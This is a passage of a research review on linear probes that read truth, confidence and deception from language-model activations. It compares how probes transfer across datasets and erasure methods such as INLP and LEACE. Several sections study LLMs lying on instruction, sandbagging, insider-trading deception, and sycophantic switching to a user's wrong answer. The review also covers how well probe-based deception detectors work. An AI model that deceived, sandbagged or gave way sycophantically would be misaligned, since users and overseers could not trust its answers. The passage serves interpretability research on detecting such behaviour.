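For Mistral-7b-instruct, this baseline scored 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on Winobias and 0.71 on mathematics. Probes trained on those datasets did better, scoring 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92. Probes trained on other datasets rarely beat the baseline. The main exceptions were within groups of similar tasks. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among three tests of common-sense reasoning. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics didn't fit this grouping.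 It was asymmetric, and Orgad and colleagues don't explain why.

Comparing a transferred probe with the logits is a good test of whether the probe is useful, but it doesn't reliably show whether tasks share a representation. If the activations contained a general confidence signal that also shaped the logits, the transferred probe and the logits would do about equally well, and subtracting one score from the other would hide the shared signal.

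Something like this may happen on tests of knowledge. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models from five families. They computed directions from the difference between average activations for correct and incorrect answers, using 50 labelled questions at a time. Directions from different knowledge benchmarks agreed with one another. The directions also tracked the answer the model would choose, and in every model and benchmark they were 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points less accurate than the best output-based method.

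Directions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were nearly orthogonal to these. On TruthfulQA, the direction beat the model's output in 11 of the 12 models. A direction computed from the answers alone recovered 96% of that direction's accuracy and also worked on ordinary true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues infer that most of the advantage comes from a signal for whether the answer text is true.

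This suggests another reason why directions might be orthogonal. A probe trained on the label "correct" may pick up the model's own choice of answer on the knowledge benchmarks, and the truth of the text on TruthfulQA. The model would then represent two properties, each of which could look the same in every task, rather than one property separately for each task. Transfer scores might look the same in either case.

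Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The probes predicted verification, a signal the paper connects with error detection. Their weight vectors had a cosine of only 0.132, yet the MNLI probe scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of TriviaQA's own probe. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.587 on MNLI, where MNLI's own probe scored 0.868. The paper attributes this difference to the MNLI probe finding a general signal and the TriviaQA probe finding one too specific to trivia. If that is right, a failed transfer test in one direction is weak evidence that two tasks have nothing in common.

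### Matching probes to types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues make a related argument about deception. Their probes learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. They used a language model to write pairs of these instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery. They added seven control pairs for behaviours such as joking, and 34 pairs that varied the wording without targeting any type of deception.

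They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. An analysis of variance attributed 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to the instructions, 2.7% to the layer, 2.5% to the factual statements and 0.6% to the choice of tokens. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

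Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result doesn't show that different kinds of deception need different probes. The instructions would still explain most of the variance if the same instruction pair produced the best probe for every dataset. That claim depends on whether the best instruction pair changes from one test dataset to another.

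Which probes do well depends on the dataset. A probe trained on giving convenient answers under pressure did best on MASK's questions about known facts, while probes for concealment did well on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The table compares the baseline, which uses a generic instruction to be dishonest, with the best of the 16 deception-type probes on five of the ten datasets.

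| Test dataset | Baseline AUROC | Best deception-type probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

These best-matched probes average 0.797, against 0.721 for the best single probe, but their average is inflated because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test scores. On a dataset with about 200 examples, such as MASK known facts, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.036. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed their true performance by about 0.06. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because all the probes score the same examples and their errors therefore tend to be correlated.

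Chance could therefore explain part of the difference between 0.721 and 0.797, but not the rise of 0.323 on MASK known facts. Much of that rise occurs because the baseline ranked those examples backwards. Reversing its sign alone would raise its score from 0.374 to 0.626.

The 0.721 figure isn't evidence against a shared direction either, because it isn't a general probe's score. A general probe, trained on pooled examples from all ten datasets, might score close to the task-specific probes or well below them.

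Natarajan and colleagues address the objection that the best probes were picked after the fact with two further experiments. In one, they split each dataset in half, picked the best deception-type probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. The rankings are fairly stable, although less so on datasets where every probe did badly. This rules out chance as the main reason some probes do better than others, but choosing the best probe this way still requires labelled examples from the target dataset.

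The other experiment removes that requirement by using a new test set for each of the 16 types of deception, so the matching probe is known in advance. Prompts told the model to deceive in that way or not to, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, where chance would give about three, and beat the baseline in 12. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps. However, the test sets, like the training data, rely on instructed deception, which may be easier to match than deception that arises without an instruction.

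The same experiment also produced evidence that the probes detect shared signals. Many probes scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly capture a common signal of deceptive intent. When they grouped probes by how closely their scores agreed, six types, including white lies, exaggeration and forgery, formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.85. Another six formed a looser cluster, at 0.53, and only counterfeiting did not join a cluster. The sixteen types of deception therefore correspond to far fewer than sixteen distinct signals.

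One of their examples suggests that some of the differences arise because the probes detect different things. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers an airline executive's question about known software problems. The baseline flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline may detect a departure from what the role calls for, while the overt-lie probe may detect whether the statement is false. As with TruthfulQA, these seem to be two different properties that are both called honesty.

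### Adding more training tasks

If every task had its own unrelated direction, training a probe on several tasks should not help much on a task left out of training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this after finding an apparently clear case of separate representation. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, depending on the model, while one trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The two probes' directions had a cosine of magnitude 0.08.

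Unrelated directions should give a score near 0.5, so a score of 0.18 means the TruthfulQA probe picks up something associated with the HaluEval labels, but with the opposite sign. This can happen even when the cosine between the two probe directions is small, because activations vary much more along some directions than others.

Training jointly on three datasets improved transfer to datasets left out of training in all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Qwen2-7B, the gains over training on one dataset were 31 percentage points on SciQ (science questions) and 28 on CSQA (commonsense questions). For Mistral-7B, the gains were 42 and 33 points. *The Confidence Manifold* leaves HaluEval out of its transfer averages, so these gains don't show that joint training fixes the worst failure.

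Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six pooled datasets and found that it still fell short of a task-specific probe on the seventh. However, their tasks included arithmetic, and a probe can fall short of a task-specific one while still doing much better than a probe trained on only one other task. Ying and colleagues argue that the apparently conflicting findings on transfer can be reconciled. Gains as large as those on SciQ and CSQA are hard to explain if each task's direction is unrelated to all the others, although they could come from a signal that only some of the tasks share.

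## The view that a shared direction exists and narrow training misses it

A probe trained on one dataset uses anything in the activations that predicts that dataset's labels. Some of this may be a signal for truth that appears in every kind of text, and the rest may be specific to the dataset. In a dataset of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the true statements also pair names that often occur together. A probe trained only on this dataset can't separate truth from association, so it learns a mixture of the two and fails on text where association doesn't predict truth.

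On this view, probes transfer poorly because their training data are too narrow, not because the model lacks a shared direction. Training on varied datasets should help, because their peculiarities differ while the shared signal stays the same.

### How varied data cancel a peculiarity

Suppose true and false statements differ along two perpendicular axes, truth and association, with noise of standard deviation 1 on each. True affirmative statements average 2 higher than false ones on both axes. Negation reverses the difference in association, since "Paris is not in France" is false but still pairs two associated names. True negated statements therefore average 2 higher than false ones on truth and 2 lower on association.

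The difference between the class averages is (2, 2) for affirmative statements and (2, −2) for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements scores 0.977 on new affirmative statements but 0.5 on negated ones, where the two parts of its direction cancel (2×2 − 2×2 = 0). Pooling equal numbers of both kinds gives an average difference of (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis alone. The general probe, trained on this pool, scores 0.921 on each kind.

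The two task-specific directions are perpendicular here even though both contain the same truth signal. The general probe still trails the task-specific probes by 0.056, because each of them also gains from the association. So the gap can persist even when the tasks share a direction.

The equal-noise model gives exactly these scores for two tasks with unrelated directions. The same plane can be described by a truth axis and an association axis, or by one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, and no test on these two tasks can distinguish the descriptions. Testing the pooled probe on a third task, such as comparisons of numbers, can. The probe should also work there if there is a truth axis, but should score 0.5 if every task has its own unrelated direction.

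The example extends to *n* training datasets, each with its own perpendicular peculiarity as strong as the shared signal. On an unseen dataset, the separation is

$$s=\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

This gives an AUROC of 0.84 with one training dataset, 0.90 with four and 0.91 with fourteen. As more datasets are added, the AUROC approaches 0.921, which is below the task-specific probe's 0.977. More examples from the same datasets wouldn't help, because each dataset's peculiarities run through all its examples and don't average out.

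### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on affirmative statements only, and other researchers later found that it failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied such failures in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their datasets contained simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negations and other variations.

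Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. At one layer of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and the negations of those statements separated along a roughly perpendicular one. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and aligned in later ones. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y" in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent more abstract properties.

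They then trained probes on statements with and without their opposites, and found that including the opposites improved transfer. For cities, most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probe may only have learned to handle the word "not". The result for numbers is stronger evidence for a shared direction, because "smaller than" contains no negation and number comparisons look nothing like most of the test data. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements correctly.

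Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were merely detecting probable text. They trained other probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as the negated Spanish statements, whose truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89. Text probability alone therefore can't explain the transfer.

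Their results left open whether there was one general direction or several narrow ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, addressed this by fitting two directions at once. They approximate the activation of statement *j* in dataset *i* as

$$\hat a_{ij}=\mu_i+\tau_{ij}\,t_G+\tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here *μ*ᵢ is the dataset's average activation, *τ*ᵢⱼ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p*ᵢ is +1 for affirmative datasets and −1 for negated ones. The vector *t*_G is the general truth direction, and *t*_P is a truth direction whose sign depends on the statement's polarity (affirmative or negated). Truth therefore lies along *t*_G + *t*_P in affirmative statements and along *t*_G − *t*_P in negated ones. With balanced data, the least-squares fit makes *t*_G the average of these two directions and *t*_P half their difference.

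Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions to LLaMA3-8B activations for five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. Classifying by *t*_G gave high accuracy on both affirmative and negated statements, while classifying by *t*_P gave high accuracy on affirmative statements and nearly zero on negated ones. They centred each dataset separately for this test, so it shows that *t*_G generalises but not that one threshold would work for every dataset. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

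They acknowledge that an affirmative direction and a negated direction would span the same plane as *t*_G and *t*_P. They prefer the general direction because true and false number comparisons separate along *t*_G but not along *t*_P. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data. This is the third-task test described above, and the result favours a truth axis, at least for short factual statements.

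Their lie detector builds on this result. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the detector projects each activation onto a truth direction and a direction that predicts polarity, then combines the two scores in a weighted sum. It is therefore still a linear probe, and the polarity score in effect gives affirmative and negated statements different thresholds. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies the model told in more realistic scenarios. Ordinary logistic regression did about as well on unseen topics but worse on unseen types of statement and on the realistic lies.

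### More capable models

In the two-axis example, a probe trained on affirmative statements beats chance on negated ones only if the truth signal is stronger than the association signal. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this test on eight Llama models and the same six topics. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard.

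Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction and that the failures come from the model, not the probe. But the same failures would occur if a model had a truth direction but also had a stronger association signal. Bürger and colleagues' results favour this explanation for LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, where they found a general direction. Bao and colleagues may be right about the 7B model. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, its activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

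Bao and colleagues also found a case where the usual gap is reversed. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, probably because MMLU contains many questions the model can't answer, whose correct labels don't correspond to anything the model has learned. Simple statements give cleaner labels, which apparently can matter more than similarity to the test data.

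Filtering answers with the probe moderately increased the share that were correct. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of all the sampled answers were correct. The probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct.

### Many datasets and few examples

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of variety on a much broader range of tasks. They trained probes on up to 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks: closed-book question answering, summarisation and sentence completion. A probe they trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54.4% on the eight test datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The logistic regression probe trained on all 14 tasks averaged 69.2% on the same eight.

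Accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose as the researchers added training tasks, but the number of examples per dataset hardly mattered. Ten examples from each, about 410 in total, worked about as well as 800 from each. We would expect this if each dataset's peculiarities were the main obstacle, although Liu and colleagues suggest that linear probes may simply need little data.

Two of the test datasets, the original short-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, overlapped with the training data, which included versions with the answers rewritten as full sentences. The probe's accuracy on these two was 63.9% and 71.4%, no better on average than on the rest, so the overlap can't explain most of its success.

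Adding the test dataset's own examples to the pool affected the two kinds of probe very differently. The table shows average accuracy on the eight test datasets.

| Probe | Test task absent from training | Other datasets from the test task added | Test dataset added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Difference of averages | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |

In the *n*-dataset model above, one more dataset among 40 should barely change the pooled direction. The difference-of-averages probe accordingly improves by only 1.2 points from the first column to the last. Logistic regression, which can give extra weight to features that matter only in the test dataset, improves by 9.8 points. So most of its improvement probably comes from information specific to the test dataset rather than from a better estimate of a shared direction.

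For logistic regression, the two summarisation datasets account for more than half of the rise between the last two columns. Accuracy increased from 65.6% to 90.2% on XSum and from 85.3% to 95.9% on CNN/Daily Mail. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries in both, so the probe may have learned to recognise their style.

Liu and colleagues found that the difference-of-averages probe transferred better to unseen tasks in two other models. It reached 73.9% in LLaMA2-13b-chat and 77.1% in Mistral-7b, compared with 70.5% in LLaMA2-7b-chat.

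### Instruction-tuned models and GPT-2

*The Confidence Manifold* reports larger gains from varied training and gives task-specific scores for comparison. Llama-3.2-3B gained 24 points on SciQ and 23 on CSQA. Including the Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B results described earlier, gains on these two datasets range from 23 to 42 points.

The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CSQA and FEVER (a set of claims to verify). The last column averages the scores of probes trained on each dataset separately. Those probes use eight directions in the activations while the others use five, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

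| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

In the five instruction-tuned models, the held-out-task probes score 0.03 to 0.14 lower than the task-specific ones. Joint training therefore recovers much of the loss, but how much depends heavily on the model and also on the dataset. Llama-3.2-3B gained 15 points on average but much more on SciQ and CSQA, so its score on FEVER must not have improved.

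GPT-2 gained almost nothing, and GPT-2-Large gained only 5 points. These models contain some signal for correctness, since the task-specific probes do better than chance, but joint training didn't produce a probe that transfers. All the models below a billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones were instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

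Another result supports the idea that narrow training hides a shared signal. A TruthfulQA probe using all 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2-7B's activations scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CSQA. Restricting the probe to the five directions most closely associated with the TruthfulQA labels raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.61. This change added no new data, so the full probe must have been using features that worked only on TruthfulQA.

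However, the first column of the table may exaggerate the benefit of variety. TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions, which may make it an unusually poor training set for probes tested on other tasks. A joint probe tested on SciQ also trains on CSQA, and a probe trained on CSQA alone might have done nearly as well. A fairer comparison would set the joint probe against the best single-dataset probe for each test dataset.

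Some probes trained on a single dataset do transfer well. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online research report, describes about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets. It measures "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average, although it was trained on DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset.

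These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because guessing also recovers much of the best probe's accuracy. If the best direct probe is 90% accurate on a two-way choice, guessing recovers 56% of that accuracy, and recovering 80% means being right 72% of the time. For most datasets, the method also compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which avoids errors from a misplaced threshold. Even so, the results show that a single dataset is not always too narrow to train on, and that its usefulness for training is hard to predict from its subject.

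### Syntax in eleven languages

An older study of grammar, *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020), includes the comparison with the best single source. Chi and colleagues asked whether a model trained on 104 languages represents sentence structure the same way across languages. They described each sentence's structure with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

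Their probe is a linear transformation rather than a classifier. It maps each word's activation *h* to *Bh*, and they train the matrix *B* so that the squared distance between two words' transformed activations approximates the number of links between those words in the tree. They then reconstruct a tree from these distances and calculate the percentage of its links that are correct. The bottom row of the table shows the result for a model with randomised layers.

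| Training data for the probe | Average of 11 languages | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test language only | 76.8 | 81.3 | 66.3 |
| All 11 languages | 74.1 | 80.3 | 57.8 |
| The other ten languages | 70.4 | 76.4 | 51.3 |
| Best single other language | 68.5 | 74.3 | 51.1 |
| Randomised model | 52.9 | 61.2 | 41.1 |

The gap between the general and language-specific probes averages 2.7 points, but it is 1.0 for French and 8.5 for Chinese. Training the general probe without the test language widens the gap by another 3.7 points on average. That probe still achieves about 70% of a language-specific probe's improvement over the baseline, which is strong evidence that the languages share much of their representation of syntax.

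Training on ten languages beats training on the best single language by only 1.9 points. But Chi and colleagues picked that language after seeing the scores, which requires labelled sentences in the test language. Using ten languages therefore helped partly because it removed the need to know which one was best. Joint training in *The Confidence Manifold* may help partly for the same reason.

The held-out score is stronger evidence of sharing than the general probe's score, because the held-out probe can't have learned features that exist only in the test language. The difference is greater here than for an ordinary linear probe, since accuracy levelled off only when the transformation had 64 to 128 dimensions, enough for a probe to hold separate features for several languages.

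### Which signal the tasks share

A general probe with only one direction can still score well on pooled tasks by adding up unrelated directions. A high score on an unseen task is therefore better evidence for a shared signal, but it doesn't show that the signal represents truth.

In some of these experiments, the probe may have learned to detect the model's confidence in an answer. *The Confidence Manifold* compares its probes with the probability that Qwen2-7B assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. This probability had an AUROC of 0.95 on SciQ and 0.93 on both FEVER and CSQA, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A probe that detected this confidence would transfer well among the first three datasets and fail on TruthfulQA, similar to the pattern Armstrong and colleagues found with knowledge benchmarks and TruthfulQA.

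A probe can also transfer to unseen tasks through a shortcut they share with the training data. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for several training datasets and four of the eight test datasets, so a probe could transfer to those four by recognising machine-written text. That can't explain its results on the other four, which came with their own wrong answers. Without training on any of those tasks, logistic regression was 77% accurate on SciQ and between 62% and 71% accurate on the three sentence-completion datasets.

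## The view that general and task-specific directions coexist

One model can yield both probes that transfer poorly and a good general probe, though these results seem to support opposite conclusions. Suppose its activations contain a direction that separates true from false statements in every domain, others that work in a few domains, and others that work in only one. A probe trained on logical statements will use every direction that works for logic, including narrow ones that may cause errors in other domains. A probe trained on all domains will rely more on the broad directions.

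Ying and colleagues call this view the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They argue that a probe can fail to transfer because its training missed a general direction, and that good transfer doesn't rule out narrower directions in the same activations. On this view, the gap arises because a task-specific probe can use both general and narrower directions.

This resembles the earlier example of a shared truth axis combined with a peculiarity of each dataset, but Ying and colleagues treat the narrow directions as part of how the model represents truth, not as artifacts of the data.

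### Five types of truth and two kinds of lying

Their main datasets contain true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, starting with true claims and negating them. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing dataset, and each pairs a description of an action with a verdict on whether it is wrong.

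For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to record its own answers. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the matching honest example, the same user proposed the model's original answer and the model gave it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time.

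In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model pretends to be dishonest and a true statement counts as a lie. Ying and colleagues also used three existing tests of deception, covering insider trading, role-play and sandbagging. The table shows their main results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | Same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
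| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The truth types | About 0.28 |
| All domains | Each domain | On a par with the best individual probes |

The transfer among truth types may partly reflect how Gemini made the false statements. One of its methods was to add "not" to a true claim, so in four of the five datasets "not" appears mostly in false statements. A probe that detected negation would transfer among those four. It shouldn't do well on the ethical examples, but the probes for the truth types transferred to those and to some of the deception tests.

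### What the joint probe can detect

The joint probe succeeds on expectation-inverted lying, so its direction cannot simply track literal truth. The expectation-inverted examples are simple factual claims, much like the empirical ones, but a true claim counts as a lie in the expectation-inverted dataset and as honest in the empirical one. A direction that tracked literal truth would rank one of the two datasets backwards. The joint probe must either detect something like whether a statement is what the context calls for, or add up signals that each work in only one context.

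The score of 0.28 can also arise in the earlier example, where a truth signal is perpendicular to a signal for what the task calls for. If the truth signal separates the classes by 3.1 standard deviations and the other signal separates them by 2.5, each task-specific probe scores 0.998 on its own task, and the expectation-inverted probe scores 0.28 on ordinary statements. In the pooled probe, the truth signal cancels out and the other signal remains, which gives 0.96 on both tasks.

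Pooling had the opposite effect in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The labels there referred to the true answer in every context, so the called-for signal cancelled. What a general probe detects therefore depends on how the researcher labels the tasks. But the two-signal example can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts 0.28 for transfer in both directions, and probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying.

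### Removing the general directions first

A good joint probe shows only that some direction works everywhere. To find narrower directions as well, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced as a way to remove a protected attribute from a model's representations. INLP repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, and call its weight vector *w*.
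2. Remove each activation's component along *w*, by replacing *x* with *x* − (*w*ᵀ*x*/‖*w*‖²)*w*.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.

*Null It Out* explains that one round of projection often doesn't remove all the information about a label, because several directions can each partly predict it. This is useful to Ying and colleagues because each round yields another direction perpendicular to the earlier ones.

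Their version, stratified INLP, has two stages. They first ran INLP on all domains together and extracted five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the later ones also did well across domains. They then extracted and removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, three for one group and six for another. In the second stage, they ran INLP on each domain separately and extracted four directions per domain. These were highly accurate on their own domain, but their accuracy on the others was mostly close to 50%.

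INLP can find several perpendicular directions even when the data contain only one signal. Suppose the classes differ by 6 standard deviations along a single direction, and chance errors in training give every probe a cosine of 0.8 with the remaining signal. The first probe is 99% accurate, and projecting out its direction removes most of the signal but not all of it. The next four probes are 93%, 81%, 70% and 62% accurate, so INLP would report five general directions instead of one. There is evidence that this happens in practice. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, based on class averages, hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

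The evidence for domain-specific directions has other weaknesses. Ying and colleagues removed shared directions until little information that worked across domains was left, so the remaining directions unsurprisingly transferred badly. They also used their judgement to decide how much to remove. The main text describes 14 shared directions, but an appendix describes more than 20.

They also report the second-stage results as accuracies, so different midpoints could explain some of the scores near 50%. AUROC for the same directions would show whether those low scores come from the direction or the threshold.

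Even a direction that really works in only one domain may not represent truth. For example, if a certain phrasing appeared only in the false fictional statements, a direction that tracks it would remain after the first stage and look like a direction for fictional truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written data may contain spurious features.

### Erasing one domain at a time

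Their other method looks for directions of intermediate generality. It uses LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from *LEACE* (2023), which removes the linear relationship between activations and a label while changing the activations as little as possible. Let *δ* be the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, *Σ* the covariance of the activations, and *μ* their overall average. For a true/false label, LEACE replaces *x* with

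$$x'=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction measures how far an activation lies along the direction that best separates true from false. Subtracting the fraction times *δ* from each activation makes the two class averages equal. A linear classifier trained on the resulting activations cannot achieve a lower training loss than one that gives every example the same score.

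Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type's signal from the activations of every domain. They then retrained a probe on each domain and tested it on all of them, and repeated this for each truth type. Three things happened:

- Scores on the erased type fell to about 0.5.
- Probes for the other types still scored almost perfectly on their own data.
- Those probes kept transferring to some domains but failed on others, and which ones failed depended on the type erased.

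*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If every true statement scores 0, while three-quarters of false statements score 1 and the rest score −3, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROCs near 0.5 suggest that this wasn't a problem here.

The second finding shows that the truth types don't all share exactly the same direction. If they did, erasing one type would have erased the rest. But the directions may still be very similar, because LEACE removes at most one direction for a true/false label, and when classes are far apart, a small remaining part of the signal is enough for a near-perfect score.

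Transfer can also fail selectively when the directions are similar. In one example from the equal-noise model, the classes are 10 standard deviations apart. The logical and fictional truth directions each have a cosine of 0.9 with the empirical direction and 0.81 with each other, so all three lie within 36° of one another. Before erasure, the logical probe scores almost 1 on fictional statements. After the empirical direction is erased, retrained logical and fictional probes still score 0.999 on their own data but only 0.5, or chance, on each other's. Transfer fails because the empirical direction contained everything the other two had in common.

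Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts, each shared by a particular set of domains. The parts shared by three to six domains had the most capacity, which they take as evidence that many directions are shared by some domains but not all. However, the model assumes that erasing a domain removes every part it shares with other domains. LEACE removes only one direction, so small angles between similar directions could appear in the fit as separate parts. The erasure results are good evidence that the truth types differ, but weaker evidence about how many intermediate directions there are.

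### How post-training moves sycophancy

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to change how closely sycophantic lying resembles other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. A third, smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, as did the Qwen models with the stronger regularisation mentioned earlier.

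The amount of shared structure can vary within a model family depending on training, and a general probe that works on a base model may need new examples after post-training. Even in the base models, though, the shared signal was too weak for reliable detection.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but whether they are depends on the measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models already give more weight to more credible sources, and that post-training makes models hold their answers more firmly. Post-training therefore appears to reduce sycophancy when it is measured by how often a model changes its answer within a single turn. However, the tendency to give way when a user pushes back later in a conversation does come from post-training. The sycophancy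 dataset contains single-turn answer changes, so a change in how models represent them may not explain why chat models give way more in later turns.

The stage of post-training may also matter. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less sycophantic, with either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning rotated the low-dimensional subspace associated with sycophancy by 22–25° on average, and DPO rotated it by about 10°.

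Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry, while preference training mostly preserves it. But DPO, their preference training method, also changed the behaviour much less. On one of their behavioural scores, the models trained to be more and less sycophantic scored 0.886 and 0.442 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.370 and 0.342 after DPO. They also didn't measure whether the subspace moved away from other kinds of falsehood, so their experiment suggests that fine-tuning could have caused the Llama result but doesn't confirm it.

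### Whether a general direction is only a sum

Ying and colleagues found that adding a general direction to the model's activations slightly worsened its preference for correct answers, while adding most domain-specific directions improved it. They suggest that their general directions may therefore be sums of domain-specific ones. If a general direction is only a sum, the model has no general representation of truth, and the evidence fits the view that it represents each task separately.

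Stratified INLP can't settle whether general and task-specific directions coexist. In the equal-noise model with *K* tasks, removing the pooled direction leaves each task with a remainder, and any two remainders have a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1). This cosine is the same whether the original directions were perpendicular or had a cosine of 0.5, so the remainders carry no information about whether the tasks shared a general direction.

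It is better to test a probe on a domain left out of training, as in the earlier held-out-task comparisons. The ordinary transfer experiments already do a version of this, and their results vary by domain. A probe trained on definitional statements scores 0.99 on empirical ones, which is hard to explain without a shared signal, even if part of that signal is negation.

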